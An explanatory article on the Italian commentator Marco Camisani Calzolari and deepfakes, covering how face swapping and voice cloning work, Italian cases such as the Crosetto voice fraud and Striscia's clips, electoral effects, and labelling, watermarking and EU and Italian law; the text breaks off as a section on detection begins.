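# Marco Camisani Calzolari on deepfakes: his demonstrations, warnings and proposed defences

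## Who Camisani Calzolari is and how he demonstrates deepfakes

Marco Camisani Calzolari, born in Milan in 1969, is an Italian-British author, university lecturer and television presenter who explains digital technology to a general audience. Much of his work concerns digital fakes, such as automated accounts that pass for people, invented news, and text messages that falsely appear to come from a bank. Deepfakes are another example. They are a kind of synthetic media (images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do.

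He was working as a technician for the radio producer Claudio Cecchetto when Cecchetto saw potential in his passion for technology and he ended up on air, he told Maffioletti (2026) in *L’intelligenza artificiale è una bomba che viene messa per strada*, an interview for the Corriere della Sera. He moved into television on La7 in 2001, moved to Britain in 2008 and later appeared on Rai 1. In 2012 he drew attention abroad with an algorithm that he said could tell genuine Twitter followers from bots (automated accounts) by signs such as a name, a photograph, punctuation and at least 50 posts. He ran it on the followers of well-known people and companies, and the results cast doubt on the popularity of several, including the comedian and politician Beppe Grillo. He published *The Fake News Bible* in 2018 and *Cyberhumanism*, which shares its name with a philosophy he founded, in 2023.

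Most Italians know Camisani Calzolari from *Striscia la Notizia*, the satirical news programme on Mediaset's Canale 5. He was its correspondent and scientific consultant on digital matters for ten years, according to Tgcom24's *Attacchi hacker e IA, Camisani Calzolari* (2026). By November 2026 the press was calling him a former correspondent, though no source gives a date for his departure. The most likely explanation is that his job ended when the programme did. Dagospia's *“Striscia”, fake you!* (2026) reported in August 2026 that *Striscia* would close after 38 years, and by late October Zazoom's *Che cosa fanno oggi gli storici inviati di Striscia la notizia* (2026) had described what its former correspondents went on to do.

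Besides warning the public about technology as an entertainer, he advises the Italian authorities on it. The State Police made a series of prevention videos with him in 2022 and named him an honorary officer in 2024. Since 2023 he has sat on the prime minister's office's thirteen-member AI committee, which helped to write Italy's AI law, and since August 2024 he has been an expert for the National Cybersecurity Agency. He teaches at the Vita-Salute San Raffaele University in Milan and has more than two million followers on social media. He told Maffioletti that he has moved to the United States, where he follows companies as they introduce AI.

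Camisani Calzolari is wary of AI but not hostile to it. "I am cautious, I use it and I suggest using it", he told Italpress in *Camisani Calzolari “Con l’IA è facile entusiasmarsi, ma serve prudenza”* (2026), adding that people should take every precaution. He told Maffioletti that AI is like a bomb that somebody leaves in the street to see what happens, and also like a car without a seat belt, driven on the motorway by people who have never learned to drive. The car comparison is the better guide to his work. He opposes banning social media for minors because he thinks bans are "always a bit blind", and he told Tgcom24 that preaching to the young is pointless. Both views give him good reason to show people how deepfakes work.

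### How a face is replaced and a voice copied

The word "deepfake" dates from 2017 and comes from the nickname of a Reddit user (Cazzaniga, 2023). It joins "fake" to "deep learning", the training of neural networks with many layers.

The face-swapping method of those early years relies on an autoencoder, a network made of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from that list. To put the face of a politician, B, on an actor, A, the maker collects many pictures of both and trains one shared encoder, *E*, and a separate decoder for each person, *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub>. Training adjusts the network until *D*<sub>A</sub>(*E*(*x*)) closely resembles *x* for any picture *x* of the actor, and *D*<sub>B</sub>(*E*(*x*)) does the same for any picture of the politician. Because both faces pass through the same encoder,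 its numbers come to represent what the faces share, such as where the eyes point, how wide the mouth is open, how the head tilts and where the light falls. Each decoder learns the features peculiar to one person. The maker then encodes a frame of the actor, *x*<sub>A</sub>, and rebuilds it with the politician's decoder, computing *D*<sub>B</sub>(*E*(*x*<sub>A</sub>)). The result is the politician's face with the actor's expression. Software repeats this for every frame, pastes the new face over the old one, matches the skin tone and blends the edges. Later systems learn from huge collections of faces in advance and can work from a few pictures of the target, sometimes one. Public material is usually enough, and MalpensaNews (2026) names photos and videos on social media as the material makers use to reconstruct a face and its expressions.

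Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from a recording of it. One common design uses three neural networks. The first, trained on thousands of speakers, turns a short recording of the target into a list of numbers describing that voice. The second combines this list with any text the maker types to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. The third, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audible sound. Because the first network has already learned how voices differ, it needs little of the new voice. MalpensaNews reports that a few seconds from a voice message or a video posted online are enough. Another approach, voice conversion, takes a person's speech and changes only the character of the voice, keeping the speaker's timing and emphasis. Al Jazeera's *AI now sounds more like us* (2025) cites research in which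 people mistook 58 percent of AI voice clones for humans. That figure measures whether a voice sounds human, which is an easier test than whether it sounds like someone the listener knows well.

Someone making a deepfake can use either technique alone. An actor who can imitate a person's voice only needs to fake the face, and a phone scammer only needs to fake the voice.

### What he has shown the public

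Public sources do not document Camisani Calzolari making a deepfake or cloned voice, or playing one and then revealing it as fake. They also record no comment by him on any of the videos discussed below. He may well have done both in ten years of television and on a social media channel with two million followers. But without a dated segment, it is impossible to say whose face he used, with what tool, whether that person agreed, or when he told the audience it was fake.

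Camisani Calzolari's documented work covers related kinds of deception. In November 2022 the police announced "Cyber Hygiene", a campaign of short videos that the postal police, the branch responsible for online crime, had made with him. Polizia di Stato's *Postale* (2022) lists eleven topics, including revenge porn, phishing, fake financial advisers, a parcel scam and bogus bank text messages. Neither deepfakes nor cloned voices are on the list, although *Striscia* had by then been airing deepfakes for three years. The police said they had chosen the offences that most alarmed users, so the omission probably reflects the complaints they were receiving in 2022 more than any view of his about the technology.

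A second trace comes from an article on voice-clone scams in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI. In a passage on frauds that need no AI, the article cites a case that Camisani Calzolari had reported for *Striscia*, in which scammers set up fake profiles of famous people and used them to start private conversations with their victims. Deepfakes make this kind of impersonation easier, but the case does not show how he would present a synthetic face or voice.

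### Demonstration, satire and disinformation

*Striscia*, the programme he worked for, has a much fuller record with deepfakes than he does, though no source connects him with making its clips. Those clips, and two other Italian videos from the summer of 2026, show how hard it can be to tell a deepfake demonstration from similar videos.

A demonstration shows people a fake and then tells them it is fake. Satire relies on viewers recognising that the real person would never have said such a thing. Disinformation, false content spread with the intention to deceive, fails when people recognise it, and so does fraud. MalpensaNews describes fake videos in which the chef Carlo Cracco and the influencer Chiara Ferragni advertised investment platforms that did not exist. These videos would have earned nothing if they had been labelled as fake. *Minaccia dei deepfake* (2026), from the Swiss police's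 crime prevention service (SKPPSC), lists more such uses, including manipulating public opinion, taking over somebody's identity, harassment and doctored pornography.

The picture alone doesn't show whether a video is satire or disinformation. A video shown as satire in the evening can become disinformation the next morning if somebody cuts out the laughter and reposts it.

*Striscia*'s fake Matteo Renzi is the oldest of the four cases. On 23 September 2019, days after the former prime minister had left the Democratic Party, the programme showed what looked like an off-air recording of him gossiping about the government crisis. Blitz Quotidiano reported the next day that the fake Renzi said the party's leader, Nicola Zingaretti, had the charisma of Bombolo, a comic actor from popular films of the 1970s and 1980s, and that Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte had the face of a little priest. He also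 made fun of President Sergio Mattarella. The paper remarked that a distracted viewer would think it really was Renzi.

Lines like these are broad enough to count as clues, and regular viewers of a satirical programme expect impressions, so satire is the right word for it. Still, presenting it as an off-air recording was an odd choice, because *Striscia* also broadcasts genuine ones. Later, on 11 May 2020, the programme showed a deepfake of the presenter Mara Venier talking about her colleague Flavio Insinna's off-air recordings, followed by an off-air recording of Venier berating the people who worked with her. Blitz Quotidiano's *Striscia la Notizia e il fuori onda misterioso di Mara Venier* describes the second clip as authentic, at least according to *Striscia*, and viewers had little else to go on.

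Another follow-up to the Renzi clip had fewer clues that it was fake. *Striscia* broadcast an interview in which a deepfake of the football manager Massimiliano Allegri called the people at Juventus, the club that had recently let him go, cold and dishonest. A manager in his position might think that. Blitz Quotidiano judged that the technology made the falsification barely noticeable and that some people might believe it.

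In August 2026 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ruled against RTI, the Mediaset company responsible for *Striscia*, after a complaint from Enrico Mentana, director of the news programme on the rival channel La7. *Striscia* had used AI to manipulate his image and voice in clips that placed him in his own broadcaster's studio and attributed to him statements he had never made. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data Protection Authority*, the Garante found that the public could have believed the clips because the images were realistic, the manipulation was hard to notice and the statements were plausible. The clips carried warnings that they were artificial, but the Garante found these were not clear, obvious and comprehensible enough for all television viewers and social media users.

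A person's face and voice are personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, so making a deepfake of someone is a way of processing their data. The Garante found breaches of Article 5, which requires processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and Article 25, which requires data protection "by design and by default". Article 25 obliges an organisation to build in safeguards when it plans the processing, which for a deepfake seems to mean designing the notice along with the clip. The Garante issued RTI a formal warning and prohibited it from using Mentana's data in this way again, except to keep the material for possible court proceedings. Il Sole 24 Ore mentions no fine and carries no reply from the company.

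None of these reasons depends on what the makers intended. The Garante asked what an ordinary viewer would take the clip to be, and by that test a joke that too many people might miss is as misleading as a lie. Satirists can fairly object that part of the pleasure of a good impression is the second or two of doubt, and that labelling a parody throughout makes it worse. Article 85 of the GDPR also tells member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including artistic expression. But the Garante did not forbid satirical deepfakes. It said that they too must respect people's dignity and the rules on transparency, and its order covers one man's data used in one way. The mention of social media users matters because a clip shared on its own loses the studio, the presenters and the audience's habit of expecting a joke.

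It is unknown how many people the Mentana clips fooled. The Garante found that viewers could have believed them. The OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Sanctions Broadcaster for AI Deepfake Videos of Journalist*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes the harm to the public and to Mentana's reputation as having already happened, but AI wrote that summary and it gives no figures. The order had little practical effect on *Striscia*, which was about to close anyway, but it binds RTI, which is still broadcasting.

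A week later another clip circulated, this one not produced by a television programme. It appeared to show Elly Schlein, leader of the Democratic Party, and Roberto Vannacci, a former general from a right-wing movement, laughing and chatting at a reception. Zazoom's *Il deepfake di Schlein e Vannacci beccati a ridere insieme* (2026) identified it as a deepfake and reported that its creator had explained why he made it. If it was meant as a joke, the joke is that two opponents get on well in private. Nothing in the scene is absurd, since politicians who attack each other in public do sometimes laugh together at parties.

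An author's explanation can show that he did not intend to deceive, which would clear him of disinformation under the definition above. But it does little to help people who see the clip without reading the explanation. Someone else may also repost the video knowing that it is false, without saying so.

The defence ministry's video of 16 September 2026 comes closest to a demonstration. It opened a campaign called "L'informazione va difesa" ("Information must be defended") with a deepfake of the minister, Guido Crosetto, whose cloned voice fraudsters had used the year before to ask businessmen for money. Crosetto heads the ministry that published the fake, so he almost certainly consented. In the video, the fake Crosetto recalls Orson Welles's 1938 radio broadcast about a Martian landing and warns people about the traps of the internet. The video had just under 160,000 views on Instagram in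 less than a day, against 15,000 on Facebook and 10,000 on X, according to il Giornale's *Crosetto diventa un “deepfake” per mettere in guardia dai pericoli del web* (2026).

il Giornale does not record when the video tells viewers that the minister is synthetic, and a good deal hangs on that. Somebody could take the figure for the real Crosetto giving a real warning, agree with every word, and scroll on without learning that he had just been fooled. The Welles broadcast is an apt precedent for this. The paper calls it disinformation, but it was a radio play and its opening announcement said so. Listeners who tuned in late had missed the announcement.

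## What he says deepfakes threaten: elections, reputations and trust in evidence

In his recorded warnings, Camisani Calzolari talks about AI in general and never mentions deepfakes. Other people in Italy, many of them politicians, have argued that deepfakes threaten elections, reputations and trust in evidence. Camisani Calzolari's view of how people come to harm through technology fits some of these threats better than others.

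He made a version of this point in November 2026, when Maffioletti asked him about people who confide in chatbots. He said the important thing is to keep "the awareness of what is on the other side". He said chatbots guess rather than think, and that people struggle to grasp this partly because hardly anyone explains it. He made a similar complaint about banks and companies that delegate decisions to AI, which he thinks already affects people's lives without their seeing it. At a festival in Lucca a month earlier, he discussed whether AI will kill us all, and his answer started from human beings, according to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale ci ucciderà tutti?* (2026).

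The main premise is that people come to harm when they do not know what they are dealing with. This applies to deepfakes, since a viewer may mistake a synthetic minister for the real one. But the argument covers only deception, and deepfakes can also hurt people when nobody is deceived.

### Elections

A deepfake can change an election only if it is cheap enough to produce at the right moment and enough voters see it before a correction reaches them. Those voters also have to believe it, and some of them have to vote differently as a result.

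Creatori di Futuro's *Deepfake al voto, l'Italia ha un'opportunità di leadership europea*, an unsigned article calling for a law on electoral deepfakes, says a convincing deepfake takes a few minutes and a few tens of euros to make. It also notes that Italian parties signed a voluntary pledge not to use deepfakes against their opponents, though they have not kept it well.

Stefano Bonaccini, president of the Democratic Party, posted an AI-generated photo of Antonio Tajani, the foreign minister and leader of Forza Italia, wearing a red "Make America Great Again" cap. The caption read "Mai stati trumpiani" ("Never been Trumpians"). Bonaccini posted it on 5 November 2026 and it was still online two days later, according to Zazoom's *Bonaccini pubblica foto falsa di Tajani col cappellino Maga* (2026). He took it down when Forza Italia asked him to, calling it an ironic meme and adding that Tajani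 had held such a cap at public events. The Forza Italia senator Maurizio Gasparri replied that Tajani had never worn the cap, which was a free gift, and had left it with the person who offered it. il Giornale's *Bonaccini pubblica e poi cancella (su richiesta) una foto AI contro Tajani* (2026) reports both statements.

Tajani responded much more gravely. Frasca (2026), in *Sinistra, intelligenza artificiale*, quotes him appealing to all Italian politicians to defend democracy and stop "hybrid war" from bringing the country to its knees. He had some reason to feel under attack, since hackers had just put his personal data on the dark web, but that was very different from the fake photograph. Modica (2026), in *Ai, falsa foto Tajani in versione Maga*, begins by saying that some people call deepfakes the new scam of the millennium, which exaggerates the threat from this picture. It would have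 given a voter who believed it a slightly exaggerated idea of Tajani's warmth towards Donald Trump, for which there is plenty of genuine evidence, and seems unlikely to have changed many votes.

The deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, is a more serious case because a large organisation used a candidate's face and voice against him during an election. The Republicans' national campaign committee published it during the 2026 midterm campaign. It shows Talarico smiling into the camera in front of a Texas flag, with "AI generated" in very small letters at the bottom right. His words were taken at least partly from his old social media posts, so a viewer who trusted the video would be wrong to think he had said them on camera, and wrong about anything the editing had changed. Creatori di Futuro also describes a video that went further, in which the campaign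 of a Republican candidate in Georgia had Senator Jon Ossoff say things about farming and the government shutdown that he had never said. The article gives no audience figures or polling for either video.

Many voters would believe such things. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), with a representative sample of 5,750 Americans. They put an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren into a simulated news feed, as a deepfake video for some people and as an audio clip or a text headline for others. Up to half of the viewers found the deepfake credible, but the audio and the text were about as credible. If a written lie works as well as a filmed one, deepfakes worsen a problem that elections already had, but by less than the share of people fooled would suggest.

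Timing matters too, and the usual example is Slovakia's election of September 2023. Two days before the vote, during a legal pause in campaigning, an audio clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with a journalist. Both denied it at once, but the pause made the clip harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost, and many commentators called this the first election swung by a deepfake, but nobody has shown that the clip changed the result. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argue in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that the claim ignores many other factors in Slovak politics, including years of disinformation made without AI.

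The weakest premise is the last, that a fake changes votes. Some invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that 10 million people vote, 2 million of them see a deepfake, 40 percent of those believe it, and 1 percent of the believers change their vote because of it. That makes

2,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 8,000 votes,

or 0.08 percent of the total. In a very close race 8,000 votes decide the result, and in most races they make no difference. No ordinary opinion poll could detect them in either case. So when researchers report that they found no measurable effect, they have ruled out a large effect and left open a small one in the wrong place.

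The evidence seems to rule out large effects from deepfakes in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries that held elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half had no deceptive intent, and they judged that the makers of the rest could have produced something similar without AI at modest cost. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted only 27 pieces of AI content that went viral across the British, French and European Parliament elections. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay reviewed the wider research in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) and concluded that fears about AI and elections went well beyond the evidence, largely because changing a voter's mind is difficult by any method. Older work on campaigning supports them. Joshua Kalla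 and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018, and their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising in American general elections was zero.

These studies cover 2024, and the technology has improved a great deal since then. The 2026 midterms, in which official party bodies made deepfakes of named opponents, would be a better test, but they took place only a month ago.

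The preamble to an Italian bill on electoral deepfakes, published by the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of parliament, cites the Romanian constitutional court's decision of 6 December 2024 to annul the first round of a presidential election. This is a poor example because the court was mainly concerned with undeclared campaign spending and the coordinated promotion of one candidate, Călin Georgescu, on TikTok. Its ruling mentioned AI, but no deepfake was central to the case. If anything, the case supports the warning Camisani Calzolari gave in 2012, when he ran his algorithm on politicians' Twitter followers, that inauthentic accounts can make a candidate look more popular than he is.

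Deepfakes can also take up politicians' time, because a politician may have to deny a fake whether or not anyone believes it. After the August deepfake showed Elly Schlein and Roberto Vannacci dining together, Schlein publicly denied that the dinner had happened and warned about the risk to elections, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Italian Political Leaders* (2026).

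### Reputations and money

The evidence of harm is much stronger here, but deepfakes harm both the person whose face or voice they copy and the person who believes the copy. Camisani Calzolari's argument about awareness applies well to the person who might be deceived, but less well to the person who is copied.

Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, and the American actress Sydney Sweeney are the subjects of the most searched-for AI deepfakes, according to Punto Informatico's *Sydney Sweeney e Giorgia Meloni i deepfake AI più cercati*. Before Meloni took office in 2022, somebody put her face on the bodies of performers in pornographic videos and uploaded the results to an American site, where they drew millions of views over several months. Investigators traced the videos to a man in Sardinia, and prosecutors accused him and his father. Meloni sought €100,000 in damages, which her lawyer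 called symbolic. She promised to give the money to a fund for women who had suffered violence from men. It is unclear whether the court awarded it.

Few visitors to that site probably believed they were watching Italy's future prime minister, but that hardly helps her. Sexual deepfakes humiliate the person they show even when every viewer knows they are fake, because the maker has used her body, or a likeness of it, without her consent. Teaching viewers to recognise fakes does not remove this harm.

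In a later case, online critics took a fake picture of Meloni in lingerie for real and told her she ought to be ashamed. She shared the picture herself in May 2026. The Sydney Morning Herald's *Italy’s Meloni Shares Deepfake Lingerie Photo to Denounce ‘Dangerous’ Political Trend* (2026) called this an unusual step. It was unusual because it showed the picture to many people who would otherwise have missed it. Sharing it probably still helped her, because a prime minister who says a photograph is fake gets headlines around the world, while a schoolteacher in the same position reaches perhaps a few dozen readers, some of whom have already made up their minds.

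Other fakes of Meloni are harder to classify. In June 2026, AI images circulated of her with Trump in situations that never happened. In a statement carried by Milano Post's *De Corato (FdI), politica non diventi fabbrica dei falsi* (2026), Riccardo De Corato, a politician from her party, asked whether a deputy of the opposition Five Star Movement had helped to spread them and, if so, where they had come from, in what context they had appeared and whether users could have taken them for authentic. The last question is close to the test that the Garante applied to *Striscia*'s clips of Enrico Mentana. By that autumn Meloni was trying to protect her voice, according to ANSA's *Il voto a maggio più vicino*, which also reported that a general election in May was becoming more likely. Marco Ramilli approved, telling il Giornale's *Ha fatto bene* (2026) that even a teenager could now clone it.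 He is right about this, although he gains from public alarm because his company, IdentifAI, sells tools for spotting deepfakes.

The fraud that used the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, shows the other kind of victim. In early February 2025, wealthy Italian business people began to receive calls from somebody who claimed to work in Crosetto's office. The targets included the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli of Prada. In some cases the caller then passed them to someone who sounded like Crosetto, who told them that the government urgently needed money to free Italian journalists held in the Middle East. He said the state could not openly pay a ransom, so it was turning to trusted citizens, and the Bank of Italy would pay them back.

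Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former owner of the football club Inter Milan, believed the calls and sent nearly €1 million abroad in two transfers. Crosetto heard about the calls from people who had received them, reported the matter and told the public. Police later traced Moratti's money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it. Moratti said afterwards that it had all seemed real and could happen to anybody.

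The fraudsters relied on a well-timed story as well as a cloned voice. Iran had released the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala only a few weeks before, after negotiations that Italians had followed closely. The fraudsters also used the story to explain in advance why the request was odd and secret, and why the victim should not worry about the money. A good human impressionist could have made the same calls, but cloning meant the fraudsters no longer needed to find one.

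The fraud worked because people trusted Crosetto. Deepfakes can exploit a good reputation as well as damage one, and the better the reputation, the more useful it is to a fraudster. Crosetto lost no money, but the damage to him comes later, when a businessman hangs up on a genuine call from him.

CaraComp's *Deepfake Video Detection Tools Miss the $108M Italian Bank Scam* (2026) describes a later, much larger fraud that began with a text message and a cloned voice and cost an Italian bank $108 million. CaraComp sells face-recognition software and published the figure on its own blog, so the Moratti case, where the victim spoke publicly and police found the money, is more reliable evidence.

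### Trust in evidence

The businessman who hangs up on the real minister rejects something genuine because fakes exist. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron saw in 2019 that dishonest people could exploit this. They used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. A liar can gain this advantage even if he has never made a deepfake and nobody has made one of him, as long as his audience knows that deepfakes can be convincing.

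Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a certain politician takes bribes, and then sees a video of him taking one. How far she should change her mind depends on how many times as likely such a video is to exist if he takes bribes as if he does not. When faking video was difficult, an innocent politician would almost never appear in one, so the video might have been 100 times as likely if he took bribes. That would move her odds from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92 percent. If fakes become common and the video is only 5 times as likely, her odds rise only to 5:9, or about 36 percent.

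She has made no mistake in either case. The philosopher Don Fallis argues similarly in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2021) that deepfakes reduce how much information videos carry. This loss affects genuine videos as much as fake ones, and even viewers who are fully aware of what might be "on the other side" suffer from it. Camisani Calzolari warns that people will not realise what they are dealing with, but he is not on record as discussing people who do realise it and then stop believing things that are true.

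In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can benefit from this. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant read about a real political scandal or watched a video of it. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally round.

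Both versions of the false denial worked against written reports. They raised support for the politician, even among people outside his party, and did better than saying nothing or apologising. They mostly failed against video. The false denials barely changed general trust in the media.

The result for video is reassuring but may not last. Participants still treated video as strong evidence and text as weak evidence. Schiff and colleagues first published their findings online in early 2024, so their participants answered before anyone with a phone could make a convincing video from a sentence of text. If people come to trust video as little as they already trust text, the denials that failed in these experiments should start to work.

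Two other experiments suggest how that could happen. Barari and colleagues also asked people to sort real political videos from deepfakes. Party loyalty made a large difference to their accuracy only on the real videos, which people were ready to call fake when it suited their side. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain a deepfake of Barack Obama. More of them were left unsure than deceived, and those who were unsure then trusted news on social media less. That seems to conflict with Schiff and colleagues' finding that trust in the media held steady, but they measured trust in the media generally, and their participants had read a politician's denial rather than watched a deepfake.

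In September 2025, reporters asked Donald Trump about a video of somebody throwing a bag out of a White House window. He said it was probably AI, although his own staff had already indicated that it was real. He then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

In Italy the risk is more likely to come from careless editing. After protesters in Turin attacked a police officer on 1 February 2026, a photograph of a colleague helping him circulated in an AI-modified version. Pace and Kniukstiené reproduce the picture in *Deepfake and politics, how the rules are in Italia and Europe*, with a credit to the State Police press office. The attack was real, but anyone who wanted to play it down could talk about the photograph instead, and it was harder for the police to object.

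Bonaccini undermined himself in the same way. He says there are genuine photographs of Tajani holding the red cap, and those would have been enough to make his point about the government and Trump. By posting a false one, he gave Tajani's supporters a reason to doubt the next picture of the minister with a cap, even if it is real.

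## The defences he proposes: labelling, detection and media literacy

In November 2026, Camisani Calzolari complained to Maffioletti that AI has no seat belt and that people take it onto the motorway untrained. These are two separate problems. Manufacturers fit seat belts, which protect even drivers who never think about crashes, while training changes how people drive. For deepfakes, the seat belt would be a safeguard built into the software or the file, such as a label, and the training would be media literacy, the knowledge and habits people use to check what they see and hear.

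He has not drawn this parallel himself. He mostly recommends lessons, and is not on record as recommending any label or detection tool. He told Maffioletti that children who grow up with certain things in the family "simply know them", and that this is how his own two children learned not to scroll endlessly. He also favours learning over banning social media for minors, and said that banning a smartphone because it can do harm is like banning books because children might throw them at each other's heads.

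The comparison works for smartphones, which have many good uses, but not for software made only to undress people in photographs. The European Union now prohibits AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, the grace period for that ban ended on 2 December 2026.

He does not object to regulation as such, either. He told Maffioletti that Italy is not behind in defending people, and cited Law 132 of 2025, an AI law he had helped to write, as the first in Europe. It was the first comprehensive national AI law in the EU, but the EU's own AI Act came a year earlier.

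### Three kinds of label

Labelling means telling viewers that content is synthetic, through a visible notice (words or an icon) or a machine-readable mark. A visible notice that is part of the picture stays in copies of the file unless someone crops it out. If a platform prints the notice under the video, a downloaded copy loses it. A dishonest maker leaves it out. Even an honest notice only helps people who see it. The Republican deepfake of James Talarico had one in letters that nobody reads, as Creatori di Futuro put it, and the Garante found the warnings on *Striscia*'s clips of Enrico Mentana too unclear.

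A watermark is a pattern in a picture or sound that is too faint for people to notice but that software can detect. In a simple version, the software uses a secret key to assign +1 or −1 at random to every pixel, then makes the +1 pixels one step brighter and the −1 pixels one step darker. To check a picture later, it multiplies each pixel's brightness, relative to the picture's average, by that pixel's +1 or −1 and averages the results. This score is near 1 for a marked picture and near 0 for an unmarked one, because without the watermark the positive and negative results cancel out.

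Suppose a picture has a million pixels, whose brightness typically differs from the average by 50 steps. Chance then moves the score by only about

50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05,

so a score of 1 is 20 times the typical accident. That is how a change nobody can see in any one pixel becomes unmistakable over the whole picture.

Cropping or resizing defeats this simple version because the pixels no longer line up with the key. Newer systems, such as Google's SynthID, use neural networks to write and read marks that survive ordinary copying and compression, but they are less secure against someone trying to remove the mark. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues showed in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2024) that adding noise to a picture and then having an AI model clean it up can erase the mark while barely changing how the picture looks. A forger can also use a model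 that adds no watermark.

A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, describing its origin and edits. The camera or editing program computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters a single pixel. It then signs the hash and the list of edits with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, Microsoft, Google, Sony and the BBC.

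Dagospia's *Deepfake, fake you!* (2026), which reprints an ANSA report, says the standard attaches elements to the file that nobody can modify. This slightly overstates the protection. Any alteration to a signed record leaves evidence, but anyone can delete the record. A screenshot doesn't carry it over, and many platforms discard it when a user uploads the file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight social platforms, and only YouTube disclosed that it was synthetic, in a description viewers had to open. A dishonest maker can also point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, and the resulting record will correctly state that the camera took the picture.

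These records are therefore more useful for authenticating genuine material than for exposing fakes. They still help against the liar's dividend, which depends on genuine recordings lacking proof of authenticity. If the Turin police had published a signed original of the photograph of their injured colleague, anyone who saw the AI-modified version could have compared the two. The Bruno Kessler Foundation, an Italian research institute, recommends provenance standards and encryption for much the same reason, to ensure authenticity and trust (FBK, 2026).

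Labelling some fakes may also make the unlabelled ones more convincing. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines, and people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. People who believe a label may also still be influenced by what they saw. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to wrongdoing. Many of those who had read a warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, although the three experiments had fewer than 700 participants in total.

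### What the law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. Deployers, who use the systems in their work, must tell people clearly, by the time they first see or hear a deepfake, that it is artificial.

The disclosure duty began on 2 August 2026, as did the marking duty for new systems. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both duties now apply in full. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August, though the European Commission recommends it where feasible. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide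 turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL.

The Act has a lighter rule for work that is evidently satirical, artistic or fictional. The maker must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. People will probably disagree about what counts as "evidently". Stefano Bonaccini posted a fake picture of Antonio Tajani in a red cap three months after the duty began, and called it ironic. If the rule covers him, he still had to disclose the fake, though the irony may affect how he should have done so.

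The biggest gap is that the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate has no duty to label it. A fraudster is not exempt, but is very unlikely to label his fakes. Article 50 does not oblige social platforms to label what their users upload, although another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists marking deepfakes among the steps that the largest platforms can take to reduce risks. In *Proposta di legge di Noi Moderati*, Mara Carfagna (2025) proposed an Italian law that would oblige platforms to flag AI-generated content. She praised Law 132 as a first step and argued that parliament needed to act quickly on labelling as well.

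Law 132 punishes some of the people whom labelling rules do not stop. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) took effect on 10 October 2025, and its Article 26 added an offence, Article 612-quater, to the criminal code. The offence is causing someone unjust harm by sharing, without their consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could deceive people into thinking they are genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, but can act without one in some cases, such as when the victim is a public authority targeted because of its duties. Article 26 also raises the penalty for using deception to interfere with someone's political rights, including the vote, to between two and six years in prison when the deception involves AI.

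The offence applies only if someone shares the fake and it is capable of deceiving. The second condition fits fraud and disinformation better than sexual deepfakes. A court might have to decide whether a realistic video on a site that openly advertises fakes meets it. This is an awkward gap in a law that Camisani Calzolari describes as designed to protect people.

According to Dagospia, a further measure, Legislative Decree 160, has allowed courts since 30 September 2026 to hold organisations as well as individuals liable for deepfake offences. If an employee posts an illegal deepfake video, the company may therefore be liable too.

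### How far to trust a detector

Detection means judging whether content is synthetic by examining the content itself, either by eye or with software. Its advantage is that it does not need the maker's cooperation.

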